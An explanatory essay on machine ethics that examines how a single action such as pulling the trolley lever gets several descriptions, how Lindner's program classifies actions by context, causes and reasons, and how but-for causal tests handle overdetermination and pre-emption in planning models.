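# Describing actions for moral evaluation by machines: action types, context, causes and reasons

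## How one action can have several descriptions

The trolley problem is a thought experiment that philosophers use to test moral principles. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, trace it to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is heading for five people on a track, and a bystander can pull a lever to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. If she does, she has pulled a lever, killed one person and rescued five. All three descriptions of what she did are true, but moral rules treat them very differently. Hardly any rule concerns pulling levers, while many forbid killing and some demand rescue.

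How an action is described matters in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral judgement into robots and other computer systems. A rule such as "do not kill" forbids a kind of action, but the software that controls a robot issues commands such as "pull", which don't specify whether the action is a killing. To apply the rule, the program needs a way to connect the command to the kind of action the rule forbids.

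Lindner and colleagues' own paper of 2019 illustrates the gap. It is about automated planning, in which software searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and it adds several moral principles by which a program can check such a plan. One of them is deontological, which means that it judges actions by their own moral worth and leaves their results aside: a plan passes if every action in it has a value of zero or more. The person who writes the model supplies the values. The paper gives "pull" a zero. It gives minus one to "push", the command in a variant where the agent stops the trolley by pushing a big man off a footbridge into its path. Pulling therefore passes and pushing fails, although each leaves one person dead and five alive. Many people would agree with both verdicts, but the program did not work out either of them. If the modeller had typed minus one for "pull", the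 verdict would have flipped, and Lindner and colleagues deliberately do not require the value of an action to agree with the values of its effects. (Other principles in the same paper do look at effects, and a rule against causing harm rejects the pull.)

### Types, tokens and moral statuses

The word "act" has two uses in ordinary English. Georg Henrik von Wright pointed out in his Gifford Lectures' *Act and Ability* that murder is an act, and so is the murder of Caesar. Murder is an *action type*, a kind of action that many agents can perform on many occasions, while the murder of Caesar is an *action token*, one particular performance at one time. Saemi (2009) notes in *Intention and permissibility* that anyone can drink a cup of coffee, but one person's drinking of a particular cup happens only once. A *description* of a token names a type that it instantiates, so "she killed someone"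 describes the bystander's pull as a killing.

The descriptions that are true of a token depend partly on its *context*, the facts that hold when the agent acts, and partly on its *caused effects*. A caused effect is a fact that the action brought about or preserved, according to some stated test of causation. The definition includes preserved facts to cover cases like the pull, which saved the five people without changing anything about them, since they were alive both before and after it. Von Wright's example is holding open a door that a spring would otherwise close. The *reason* is the goal for which the agent acts, whether or not that goal justifies what she did.

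Von Wright also separates the result of an act from its consequences. The result is the change that an act must produce in order to belong to its type at all. Nobody has opened a window unless the window is, at least briefly, open. If the room then gets colder, that is a consequence, which depends on the weather outside. In the lever case, the death on the side track is a consequence of pulling the lever and the result of killing a person. People pull levers all the time without anybody dying, so no study of the command "pull" on its own could turn up a killing. (Philosophers disagree about whether the pulling and the killing are one action or two.)

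The moral vocabulary comes from von Wright as well. Von Wright's *Deontic Logic*, a paper of 1951 that he reprinted in 1957, starts from a single undefined notion, permission, and defines the other *deontic* statuses from it. If P A means that A is permitted, and ¬ means "not", then:

- A is forbidden if it is not permitted: ¬P A.
- A is obligatory if not doing it is forbidden: ¬P ¬A, for which he also writes O A.
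- A is indifferent if both doing it and not doing it are permitted: P A and P ¬A. His example is smoking in a smoking compartment.

"Permissible" means the same as "permitted". An action is *permissible under a description* if it is not forbidden as an action of the type the description names. The pull may be permissible as a rescue but impermissible as a killing. An *all-things-considered verdict* is the single judgement on the token that takes all its relevant descriptions into account. The bystander, or a robot in her place, needs this verdict before acting.

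### A record with four parts

Felix Lindner, a computer scientist at Ulm University and the planning paper's first author, later wrote a program meant to fill the gap. According to its documentation, *actions*, the program turns every action in a plan into a record with the same four parts. This is the record for the lever case:

| Part of the record | What it holds | Entry for the lever case |
|---|---|---|
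| Given name | The command | Pull |
| inContext | The facts at the moment of acting | The five are not dead; the one is not dead; the trolley is not directed to the left track |
| causes | The caused effects | The one is dead; the trolley is directed to the left track; the five are not dead |
| forReasons | The goal of the agent | The five are not dead |

The record lists the survival of the five as a fact about the starting situation, as something the pull preserved, and as the purpose of pulling. It lists the death of the one only as an effect. It contains no moral judgements, and the words "kill" and "rescue" do not appear in it.

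Those words come from an ontology. In computer science an ontology is a set of definitions in a language that a machine can process. It says what it takes for something to belong to a class, and so which classes fall under which others. An *action-type ontology* does this for kinds of action. Lindner's example for the trolley defines Kill as causing death and Rescue as causing non-death. An automatic classifier, which computer scientists also call a reasoner, then compares the record with the definitions. If everything that fits the record must also fit the definition of Kill, the classifier files the action under Kill. Nobody has to write "pulling this lever is killing" into the program. The same definition would catch a push, a shot or a dose of poison, as long as the record lists a death among the effects and the ontology recognises it as one. (The definitions use OWL, a standard language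 for ontologies.)

For the lever case, the program returns three descriptions of the action: Rescue, Kill and pull. The description can also depend on context. When an agent starts in the dark and flips a light switch twice, the program classifies the first flip as turning the light on and the second as turning it off, even though the command is the same. The plan as a whole leaves the light as it was, and the program classifies it only as a plan.

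These examples are small, and the labels depend heavily on the definitions. "Causing death" applies whether or not the agent knew about the death, wanted it or could have avoided it. The record includes the reason, but neither Kill nor Rescue uses it, as the documentation defines them. A bystander who pulled the lever to get rid of the man on the side track would get the same two labels as one who wanted to save the five, provided the effects were the same.

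### Where the idea came from

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the idea that one action can have many descriptions its modern form. In her short 1957 book, *Intention*, she asks what makes an action intentional. Her best-known example there is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. *Anscombe’s Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life, reprints the passage. Someone else has contaminated the water source with a slow poison that nobody notices until it is too late for a cure. The house belongs to a group of party chiefs and their families, who control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner has calculated that better men will take power if these people die, and he has told the man at the pump all of this.

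Anscombe describes a man who is moving his arm up and down, working a pump, filling a cistern and poisoning a household. He is also contracting certain muscles, making the pump click in a rhythm, and casting a shadow on a rockery, where it looks like a face from one spot. Anscombe sorts these descriptions by asking "Why?" in the sense that requests a reason for acting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, the man moves his arm because he is operating the pump, operates the pump because he is pumping water, and pumps water because he is poisoning the inhabitants, whom he wants dead for the sake of world peace. Each answer supplies a further description under which he acts intentionally. If asked why he was beating out that rhythm, he could reply that he was not aware of doing so, and his action is not intentional under that description.

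An action is intentional only under some of its descriptions. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it belongs to his neighbour Smith. Anscombe insists that sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* makes the point with Oedipus, whose blow was intentional under the description "striking a man" but not under "striking his father". In both cases, a moral judge would be interested in the description that the agent did not know applied.

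Anscombe was concerned with moral judgement from the start. Wiseman, in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, places the book among the disputes of 1956 to 1958, when Anscombe opposed Oxford University's award of an honorary degree to Harry Truman, the president who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On Wiseman's reading, Anscombe thought that moral philosophers had neglected the question "What is she doing?", which people must answer before they can say what sort of act they are judging. Her pamphlet against the degree depends on identifying the type of act correctly. She argued that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder, whereas a careful attack on a munitions factory that is certain to kill some innocent people is not. The description "killing" fits both acts, so a judge who uses only that description will miss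 the difference that mattered most to her.

Later writers explained where the further descriptions come from. In an example by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, someone flips a switch, turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar, without knowing that there is one. The effects of the flip provide new descriptions of what the person did. Joel Feinberg named this the accordion effect, presumably because one can stretch the description to take in more effects or squeeze it to take in fewer. Circumstances also provide new descriptions. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, notes that typing can count as preparing a handout because of the situation in which it happens. Lindner's record lists circumstances under inContext, effects under causes, and the answer to Anscombe's "Why?" under forReasons. His program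 departs from her account by listing every type whose definition the record meets, without checking whether the agent acted intentionally under that type.

To write his 1951 logic of obligation, von Wright had to decide what kinds of things can be obligatory or forbidden. He chose types of act, such as theft or smoking, rather than individual acts. His paper made deontic logic an active field of research, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL*, although the system that later became standard applies "ought" to propositions instead. Goranko (2020) reports that von Wright struggled for over fifty years with the question of what moral words apply to and changed his mind more than once.

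Under von Wright's first answer, the rules in the lever case are consistent, yet the bystander has no permitted option. Suppose that rescuing the five is obligatory and killing is forbidden. There are four combinations: rescuing with killing, rescuing without killing, killing without rescuing, and neither. In von Wright's system an act is forbidden only if every combination that includes it is forbidden, so the ban on killing rules out both combinations that include it. The duty to rescue rules out both combinations that lack a rescue. Rescuing without killing is still permitted, so the two rules are consistent. But the bystander cannot rescue without killing, because she does both if she pulls the lever and neither if she doesn't.

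Lindner (2020) combined these ideas in *Permissibility-Under-A-Description Reasoning for Deontological Robots*, which proposed that a robot should infer the descriptions of its own actions. According to the abstract, agents always act under a description, and the system derives descriptions from the sequence of actions a robot carries out, which makes specifying deontological values "very flexible". This would help because the modeller in the earlier planning paper had to attach a number to each command in each scenario, whereas a value attached to the type Kill applies to any command that turns out to be a killing.

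Building such a judge takes several steps, most of which depend on the one before. The builder must first decide whether the verdict is about the token or its types. The program then needs a model of the context, from which it can compute what the action caused, and a record of the agent's reason if reasons are to count. A classifier needs these inputs before it can sort the action under the types in an ontology. When the types support different verdicts, as Kill and Rescue do, the program needs a way to reach one. Someone also has to choose which of the many true descriptions matter morally, since the fact that the action cast a shadow on a rockery presumably does not. Outside a hand-written example, the descriptions often have to come from ordinary text, and someone has to check them against what people would say.

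## Deciding what a moral verdict is about

Lindner's program gives a single pull of the lever three labels: Rescue, Kill and pull. Suppose a robot's rules permit pulling levers and forbid killing. Four plausible claims then lead to a contradiction:

1. The bystander's pulling of the lever is her killing of the man on the side track.
2. Her pulling of the lever is permissible.
3. Her killing of the man is not permissible.
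4. If one thing is identical to another, they have all their properties in common.

If the pulling is the killing, and the pulling is permissible, then the killing must be permissible, which contradicts the third claim. Philosophers call the principle in the fourth claim Leibniz's law. A 2011 blog post, *Actions: Intentional Under Some Description? Redux*, makes the same argument about the word "intentional". Someone flips a switch intentionally and alerts a burglar unintentionally, yet flipping the switch is alerting the burglar. *Rething Metaethics with G.E.M. Anscombe* (2025) treats the moral version as an antinomy, a clash between two conclusions that both seem well supported, because the action is good under one description and evil under another.

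The argument works just as well with "rescuing the five" in place of "pulling the lever", and few people would want to start by denying that a rescue is permissible. This makes it harder to reject the second claim on the grounds that pulling this lever kills someone and so was perhaps never permissible.

For a programmer, the puzzle is what to assign the verdict "impermissible" to. It could be an individual act, a type of act, an act paired with a description, or an act paired with a reason. Each choice is meant to avoid the contradiction, and each gives the phrase "permissible under a description" a different meaning.

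### Many acts in one movement

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman would have rejected the claim that pulling the lever and killing someone are the same act. In *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) he counted acts by the properties an agent exemplifies. Pulling a lever, killing someone and rescuing the five are different properties, so the bystander performs three acts with one movement of her arm.

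Goldman called the link between such acts *generation*. Act A generates act B if the agent does B by doing A, or in doing A. The link runs in one direction only: the bystander kills the man by pulling the lever, but she doesn't pull the lever by killing him. It also carries over from step to step. If the pull generates a killing, and the killing generates making the man's wife a widow, then the pull generates that too. The acts therefore form a tree, with a bodily movement at its root. Goldman distinguished four kinds of generation, and they match the parts of Lindner's record unevenly:

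| Kind of generation | What links the acts | Example | Part of Lindner's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | An effect of the act | By moving his head, a man upsets his glasses | causes |
| Conventional | A rule that makes one act count as another | By moving his head, he indicates a refusal | inContext can hold the circumstances, but no part holds the rule |
| Simple | The circumstances alone | By declining a nomination, he breaks a long-standing tradition | inContext |
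| Augmentation | An added detail | In extending her arm, a driver extends it out of the car window | inContext can hold the place, but no part holds the manner |

In the lever case, the pull causally generates the killing. If the bystander had once promised the railway company never to touch its equipment, the pull would also break that promise. This would be simple generation, because the earlier promise is a circumstance and the pull would not have to cause anything further to break it.

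The gap for conventions is easy to fill, because a definition in the ontology could specify that a certain movement in a certain setting counts as a refusal. The lack of a place to record an action's manner may matter more. *Action and the Will* (2023), a chapter of the book *Of Moral Conduct*, extends moral obligation and responsibility to the manner of an action, arguing that people directly control most of the salient ways in which they act. If a rescuer drags someone clear far more roughly than necessary, the label Rescue doesn't show the roughness, and neither can a record with no entry for it.

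Goldman's theory has already been used to design software. Pollack's *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* describes SPIRIT, a small demonstration system that answered questions about computer mail by inferring the questioner's plan. Her model treats an action as a triple of act-type, agent and time. It connects act-types with a formula, CGEN(α, β, C), which means that acts of type α generate acts of type β when condition C holds. For instance, restricting a mail file to faculty readers prevents Tom from reading it if he is neither a faculty member nor the system manager. Likewise, pulling the lever generates a killing if a trolley is coming and someone on the side track can't get away. The condition C plays the same role as the context in Lindner's record.

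SPIRIT made no moral judgements, but a programmer could add a verdict to each triple. The triple (pull, bystander, noon) would be permissible and (kill, bystander, noon) impermissible. These are different objects, so there is no contradiction. The program could also easily explain a verdict by following the tree down from the killing to the pull and reporting the condition that connected them.

Goldman's way of counting produces too many acts. Anscombe complained that it is like treating the author of *David Copperfield* and the author of *Bleak House* as two men, when both are Dickens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a man who pumps water at noon while smiling would perform three pumpings: pumping, pumping at noon and pumping while smiling. The extra acts cause a practical problem in a moral program. If the bystander frowns as she kills the man at noon, she has killed,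 killed at noon and killed while frowning. A program that assigns minus one to each killing and adds up the values would give her minus three for one death. To avoid this, the programmer has to specify that the three entries concern the same thing she did, which is close to what Goldman's opponents believed.

Those opponents also have a difficulty with time and causation. Suppose the trolley takes a minute to reach the man. It seems that the bystander moved her arm before she killed him, and that she caused the killing by moving her arm. But if the movement and the killing are the same action, then she moved her arm before she moved her arm, and the movement caused itself.

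The encyclopedia reports several replies, all of them controversial. One is that in sentences with "before" or "causes", replacing one description of an event with another can turn a truth into a falsehood. Another is that the conclusions sound odd but aren't false, just as it sounds odd to say that a man married his widow. He did marry her, although she wasn't a widow yet. Other philosophers think of actions as processes and see the arm movement as an early stage of the killing, as an acorn is an early stage of an oak.

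A programmer can probably leave the dispute open. In a 1979 reply to a critic, Goldman described generation as a psychological structure or the manifestation of one. On this reading, the tree shows how people categorise a single doing, and both sides can accept that people do this in many ways. The tree is then a good way to organise descriptions, whether or not each one corresponds to a separate act.

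### One act, judged relative to a description

Anscombe and Davidson held that flipping the switch and alerting the burglar are one act. To avoid contradiction, they have to explain how that act can be intentional under one description and not under the other. Anscombe answered in her 1979 paper *Under a Description*, and the 2011 blog post explains her answer. She attached the phrase "under a description" to the predicate. The single act has the property of being intentional-under-"flipping the switch" and lacks the property of being intentional-under-"alerting the burglar", so we don't need to posit two objects that are identical and yet differ in their properties.

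The same treatment works for "permissible". The pull is permissible as a rescue and impermissible as a killing, just as a woman can be qualified as a dentist and unqualified as an electrician. In a program, the verdict becomes a relation with two places:

- permissible(pull-1, Rescue): true
- permissible(pull-1, Kill): false

Here "pull-1" names the token, and the program attaches each verdict to the token paired with a type. Neither line has the form permissible(pull-1), so Leibniz's law does not apply. The program also needs only one entry for the act, however many labels the classifier assigns to it.

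But "permissible" differs from "intentional". Whether an act is intentional depends on its description because of the agent's state of mind. The man with the saw knew that he was cutting a plank but didn't know that it was Smith's. The agent's state of mind doesn't explain why the lever case should get different verdicts as a rescue and as a killing, since the bystander may know that both labels apply. The most likely explanation is that moral rules are about types of action. There is a rule about killing and a rule about rescue, and pulling the lever falls under both. If so, the relative verdict isn't basic, because the program derives it from a rule about a type and the fact that the token belongs to that type.

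People could also misuse such verdicts, because every atrocity has some harmless description. Anscombe's man at the pump was pumping water, which is permissible, so his act was permissible under at least one description, but that is obviously no defence. Requiring an act to be permissible under all its descriptions would be far stricter, and it would rule out the pull because the pull is a killing. The relative verdicts alone don't settle which of these standards to use, or whether to use something in between.

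### Verdicts on types

Von Wright's 1951 answer that moral words apply only to types of act would have stopped the argument earlier. On this view, the puzzle depends on using "the pulling" in two senses. If it refers to the type of act, pulling is permitted and killing is forbidden, but nobody thinks the two types are the same. If it refers to what the bystander did on one particular day, the pulling may well be the killing, but words like "permissible" don't apply to it.

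A programmer who follows von Wright needs only a list of action types, each with a status. The list is short and applies to every scenario, and the programmer can write it before the robot acts. But the bystander at the lever wants a verdict on one particular pull, and the list doesn't provide one until someone adds a rule for getting from types to tokens.

It is hard to state when a type of action is permitted. Bentzen (2014), in *Action Type Deontic Logic*, discusses an example from Frank Veltman. There are many ways to eat a pear, and in some of them the agent also kills a person at the same time. Those performances are forbidden because killing is forbidden. If a type is permitted only when every performance of it is permitted, as in a logic Bentzen finds in work by van der Meyden, then nobody may eat a pear. Bentzen therefore permits a type of action if at least one performance of it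 is acceptable.

This gives sensible results for pears, but it means that permissions and prohibitions behave differently. Pulling levers is permitted because some pulls are harmless, so the permission doesn't extend to every pull. The prohibition on killing means that no acceptable token is a killing, so if this pull is a killing, it is unacceptable. A robot that looked up only "pull" in its list would make the same mistake as someone who defended the killer with the pear by saying that people are allowed to eat fruit. It has to look up every listed type that the token belongs to.

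Bentzen's logic also departs from von Wright. "May" and "must" still apply to types, but he explains them by starting with a set of acceptable tokens, so the moral status of types depends on that of tokens. *Action and the Will* likewise argues that ethics has to deal with both. Types are the primary indicators of what people are obliged to do, but a token can be morally significant in ways that its type doesn't determine.

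### The act together with its reason

Perhaps people really judge an action together with the reason for it, and all of these proposals leave the reason out. Two bystanders might pull the same lever at the same moment with the same effects, one to save the five and the other to get rid of the man. The philosopher Matthew Hanser and many Kantians would apply the verdict to doing something for a reason.

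The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes how the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes a mere act, such as setting the table, from an action, such as setting the table so as to be ready before the guests arrive. An action includes both the act and its end, joined by a principle of choice. Very roughly, Korsgaard's Kantian test is whether everyone could act on that principle without defeating that end.

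This idea suits computers quite well. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, argue that actions have a conditional form because they are grounded in reasons, and that machine instructions can have that form too. Pollack's model can also represent the reason. Her function "by" combines two act-types into a third, so that an agent can intend to do one thing in order to do another. A programmer would store a pair, such as (pull, save the five), and attach the verdict to it. The two bystanders would then have different entries, so the program could judge them differently.

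However, the pair doesn't remove the original puzzle, because its first half can have several descriptions too. The well-meaning bystander pulled a lever in order to save five people, but she could also be described as killing a man in order to save five people. If these are the same action, and one is permissible while the other isn't, the contradiction returns. A Kantian can reply that she acted on only the first of these principles. She was trying to redirect the trolley, and her plan would have worked equally well if the side track had been empty.

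That reply gives special standing to the agent's own description of what she is doing, which creates problems. If she pulls the lever without bothering to check the side track and kills a man there, her pair of action and reason is still blameless. Conversely, if she hates the man and would pull only to get rid of him, a verdict against (pull, get rid of the man) seems to require letting the five die because of her bad motive. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's reasons affect whether an act is permissible or only show what kind of person she is.

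### What the bystander can choose

A further objection to verdicts relative to a description, and the most serious one for a robot, is that they can be impossible to follow. Suppose the bystander asks whether she may pull the lever, and the program returns the verdict that she may do so as a rescue but not as a killing. She can't pull it as a rescue without also pulling it as a killing, because she performs the whole token or none of it. Counting acts in Goldman's way doesn't help, since she still can't perform the permissible act without the impermissible one, and a list of types leaves her with the same problem.

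The natural response is to treat each relative verdict as partial. The fact that the pull is a killing counts heavily against it, and the fact that it is a rescue counts heavily in its favour, but neither is a final verdict on the pull. The program would store a partial verdict for each relevant label of a token, and a separate field for the all-things-considered verdict, which the bystander acts on. This also removes the puzzle, because the claims that seemed to clash were partial verdicts, and something can count against an act in one respect and for it in another without the act having contradictory properties.

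To skip the list and judge an act by its one correct description, the program would need a way to choose that description. Miller (1975) looked for one in a doctoral dissertation, *Intentions and Consequences*. His starting point was that the same act can be sinful or criminal under one description, commendable under another and of no moral interest under a third. He borrowed examples from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who asked whether we should say that a man took a woman's money or that he robbed her. Miller concluded that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions picks out the correct description, and that we can require only that a description be true and not mislead the audience into believing something false.

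This test is useful in the lever case, but it doesn't produce a single label. "She pulled a lever" would mislead a court into assuming that nothing worse had happened. "She killed a man" is misleading too, since Miller held that a sentence of this form normally suggests that the agent did the thing intentionally. "She turned a trolley away from five people, and it killed someone else" is much better because it includes both the rescue and the death, but the listener still has to weigh one against the other.

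A final verdict therefore needs the partial ones, and the program needs a way to combine them. It can't simply add them up, because if the ontology contains Kill, Kill a Worker and Cause Death, the single death on the side track could count three times, as it did in Goldman's tree. It also may not be possible to outweigh every partial verdict. For someone who thinks that killing is absolutely forbidden, the label Kill already determines what goes in the final field.

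The best reason to keep relative verdicts alongside a final verdict is that they help an agent look for something else to do. Suppose the robot beside the track can also send a signal that stops the trolley. If it has only the verdict that pulling the lever is impermissible, it has no information about what was wrong with the pull or what would be better. If it also has the verdicts that the pull is acceptable as a rescue and unacceptable as a killing, it can search its commands for one that counts as a rescue but not as a killing, and it will find the signal. When there is no signal to send, the search finds nothing, and the robot has only the final verdict to go on. The most convenient arrangement for this kind of search is to store the rules with the types, work out a relative verdict for each label that fits a token, and store the final verdict with the token.

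## Modelling the context and working out what the action caused

Lindner's record of the pull lists a death among its effects, but the command "pull" only moves a lever. The man dies later, when a trolley hits him further down the track. To connect the lever to the death, a program needs an *action model*, a description of what the agent can do, what each action changes, what happens without the agent and the situation at the start. The planning paper by Lindner and colleagues contains such a model for the lever case, small enough to work through by hand.

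### The trolley as a planning problem

The model describes the world with four variables:

| Variable | Possible values | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| man | alive, dead | alive |
| men (the five) | alive, dead | alive |
| tram | start, left track, right track | start |
| lever | left, right | right |

A *fact* is a variable with one of its values, such as lever = right. A *state* gives every variable a value. The bystander's goal is men = alive, and she can either pull the lever or do nothing, which counts as an empty action in the model.

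The pull's effect depends on the state. If the lever is on the right, the pull moves it to the left, and vice versa. Researchers in AI planning call these *conditional effects*. The pull has no other effects, so its definition doesn't include a trolley or a death.

The rest is the work of an outside event called "advance", which happens at times 1 and 2 whatever the bystander does. It has conditional effects too:

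- If the trolley is at the start, it moves onto the track that the lever selects.
- If the trolley is on the right track, the five die.
- If the trolley is on the left track, the one man dies.

The event checks these conditions before it changes anything. The trolley therefore needs one advance to enter a track and a second to reach the people on it. This gives two possible histories:

| Time | She pulls the lever | She does nothing |
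|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lever moves to the left | The lever stays on the right |
| 1 | The trolley enters the left track | The trolley enters the right track |
| 2 | The man dies | The five die |

The modeller also supplies utilities. The man's survival is worth 1 and his death −1, while the survival of the five is worth 5 and their death −5. The positions of the lever and the trolley are worth 0. The first history therefore ends with a total utility of −1 + 5 = 4 and the second with 1 − 5 = −4. A moral principle uses these utilities to identify which effects are harms, but a causal test doesn't need them.

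Some earlier programs made the man's death a built-in effect of pulling the lever, which is simpler. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, object that this makes pulling a lever equivalent to shooting someone. They recommend that the action affect only the trolley's movement and that the program work out the deaths from there. The shortcut also fails when the timing changes. If the bystander pulls the lever at time 1, after the trolley has entered the right track, then in the planning model the lever moves but the trolley carries on and kills the five. The late pull doesn't change who dies, but a program with a built-in death would still report that it killed the man.

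### Context that changes the action, and context that changes the rules

In this kind of model, the context of an action is the state in which the agent performs it. The late pull has a different context from the early one because the trolley is already on the right track.

Context also explains why *actions* gives two flips of the same light switch different labels. The first flip changes the context for the second, so the same command has the opposite effect. The ontology doesn't need a rule about first and second flips, because the context has already determined the effects.

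Context can also change which moral rules apply to an action without changing the action or its effects. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, propose a way for a program to handle this. Each context has a guard formula, a statement that is true when the program is in that context. When the formula becomes true, the program updates the relevant rules or values. The programmer can use model-checking, an automatic search through a system's possible behaviours, to verify that the rules respect the users' most important values in every context.

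Dennis formalises the idea in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*. An ethical reasoner takes a situation, an "ethical encoding" (the rules or utilities) and a set of available actions, and returns the actions it allows or recommends. The trolley's position is part of the situation. A guard formula also describes the situation, but when it is true it changes the encoding.

Her example is a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants. Having the lights on is worth −1, people leaving the house is worth −1 and people being safe is worth 10. People being able to see is worth 0 or 2, depending on the context. At night, turning on the lights lets people see, so the balance is −1 in the first context and +1 in the second. A home that requires a positive balance will turn on the lights only in the second context, although the act and its effects are the same in both.

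With these numbers, a home that judged each step separately could also fail to evacuate people from a fire. In Dennis's model, people leave only if someone tries to evacuate them and they can see. If seeing is worth 0, turning on the lights scores −1 on its own, and an evacuation attempt in the dark achieves nothing, so the home would do neither. Together, the two steps score −1 for the lights, −1 for the departure and 10 for safety, which makes 8. This sum ignores a further condition in the home's moral principle, which concerns intentions. Lindner and colleagues give a similar reason for judging whole plans: a rule applied to one action at a time would forbid a small loss now even if it was necessary for a large gain later.

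A programmer can represent context in the action type or in the rules that apply to it. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, note that people classify homicides as murder, manslaughter or assisted suicide according to the context. A programmer might define assisted suicide as a separate type of action, or might use a single type, Kill, and change the rules when the patient is terminally ill and has asked to die. The separate type seems better here, because its label shows what made the difference. But when something like the value of being able to see varies with context, defining a new type for every context would soon make the ontology unmanageable.

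### Missing facts

All of this assumes that the program has the relevant facts. Dennis lists "situational awareness" as an open question. By this she means getting the information that ethical reasoning needs to start from.

The trolley model has no value for "unknown", since every state must specify whether the man is alive and where the trolley is. Sarmiento and colleagues allow a modeller to describe a problem with only some of the facts, but their implementation treats any fact not listed as true at the start as false. This is convenient for a thought experiment but could be dangerous for a robot. Suppose the robot's camera can't see far enough to show whether someone is on the side track. If nobody lists "someone is on the side track" as a fact, the program treats the track as empty and classifies the pull as only a rescue, just as it would if someone had checked that the track was empty.

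A safer method is to run the model once for each way the unknown facts could turn out. One unknown fact requires two runs. The pull is a rescue in both runs and a killing in one, so the program can report that the pull may be a killing, which gives the robot a reason to look before it pulls. However, each further unknown fact doubles the number of runs, and no run will reveal a person for whom the modeller never created a variable.

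### Comparing two histories

Once the model is complete, the most familiar way to find out what an action caused is the *but-for test*, under which an action caused a fact if the fact would not have held without the action. In the lever case, the program only has to compare the histories with and without the pull. After the pull, the lever and the trolley are on the left, the man is dead and the five are alive. None of these facts holds at the end of the history without the pull, so the pull caused all of them.

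By this test, the pull therefore saved the five. A program that compared the situation before and after the pull would miss this, because the five are alive in both. Sarmiento and colleagues also criticise before-and-after comparisons for the opposite mistake. If a hitman shoots one of the people before the trolley turns, such a comparison attributes that death to whoever diverted the trolley. The but-for test doesn't, because the victim would have died without the pull too.

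The program also needs a definition of "without the action". Lindner and colleagues replace the action with the empty action and leave everything else as it was. This choice matters if, for example, the bystander could also have sent a signal that stopped the trolley. Compared with doing nothing, the pull saved the five, but compared with sending the signal it saved nobody, because they would have lived anyway. Doing nothing is probably the better comparison for a description, since it's odd to deny that the bystander rescued the five just because there was another way to do it. Whether a better alternative was available matters for the verdict, and a program can take it into account there.

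The time at which the comparison stops also matters. If the trolley model ran for another hundred years, the man would be dead in both histories, and the but-for test would imply that the pull had not caused his death. The same problem would arise for any killing, since everyone eventually dies. The model avoids this result by ending at time 2. A program with a longer horizon would have to test whether the man would have been dead by time 2 without the pull.

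### Two shooters and two factories

In *Where Responsibility Takes You*, Canavotto (2020) illustrates a well-known weakness of the but-for test with a shooting. Alice and Carl both fire at Dan, aiming at the heart, and Dan dies. Assume that each shot was enough to kill him, which philosophers and lawyers call *overdetermination*. Without Alice's shot, Carl's would have killed him, so Alice's shot fails the test. Carl's shot fails for the same reason. If the ontology defines Kill as causing death, a program that uses this test will report that Dan is dead and that neither Alice nor Carl killed him.

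In a case of *pre-emption*, one cause produces the outcome before another can. Sarmiento and colleagues describe a village that loses its drinking water after two factories pollute the lake upstream. The village's treatment plant can clean the water only if pollution stays below a threshold. A factory that makes internet-connected speakers starts production first, and its wastewater brings the lake to the threshold. A few hours later, a medicine factory whose wastewater treatment has broken down also starts production and doubles the pollution.

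Either factory's discharge alone would have deprived the village of water, so again neither passes the but-for test. Most people would say that the speaker factory caused the loss of water and that the medicine factory, on this occasion, did not.

A defender of the test could describe the harm more precisely by including when it happened. The village lost its water at a certain hour, and without the speaker factory the village would have lost it later. This gives the expected answer for the factories, but it doesn't help with Alice and Carl if their bullets arrive together. It also counts anything that shifts a harm by a minute as a cause, so a doctor's treatment that prolongs a patient's life would be a cause of the patient's death.

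Sarmiento and colleagues point out that overdetermination is common in real disputes about pollution, suicide and economic loss. Robots could also produce it easily. If two robots fire at once and either shot alone would have caused the harm, neither shot counts as a cause under the but-for test.

### Leaving out parts of a plan

Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm principle deals with some of these cases. Under this principle, a plan is permissible only if every harmful fact that holds at the end would still hold if the agent had left out any one of her actions, any combination of them, or all of them.

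A poisoner gives someone two doses, each lethal on its own. The victim would still die if only one dose were left out, so under the ordinary but-for test, neither dose counts as a cause of death. If both were left out, the victim would live and the plan would fail.

Leaving out an action can make a later one impossible. If a burglar never opens the door, he can't walk through it. The program then skips the impossible step and carries on with the rest of the plan. It also recalculates the conditional effects, which may differ from those in the original history.

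Deleting the whole plan at once isn't enough to identify what each action caused. Suppose an agent flips a light switch twice and the room ends up dark. It would also have been dark without either flip, so the plan as a whole made no difference to whether the light was on at the end. But if she had left out just one flip, the light would have ended up on. Each flip is therefore a but-for cause of the final darkness, although the two together are not. This is also why the program has to check a flip's immediate effects to call the first one "turning on".

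Trying every combination takes a lot of computation, because a plan with n actions has 2ⁿ of them. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking the principle is co-NP-complete, which roughly means that no known method stays fast for long plans in the worst case.

The principle applies only to the final state, so it allows a plan that injures someone and later heals the injury, unless the modeller adds a fact that permanently records the injury. But it forbids a plan that heals an existing injury and then inflicts it again, because the patient would have ended up healthy without the second step. An earlier rule by Weld and Etzioni would allow the second plan because the injury was there from the start.

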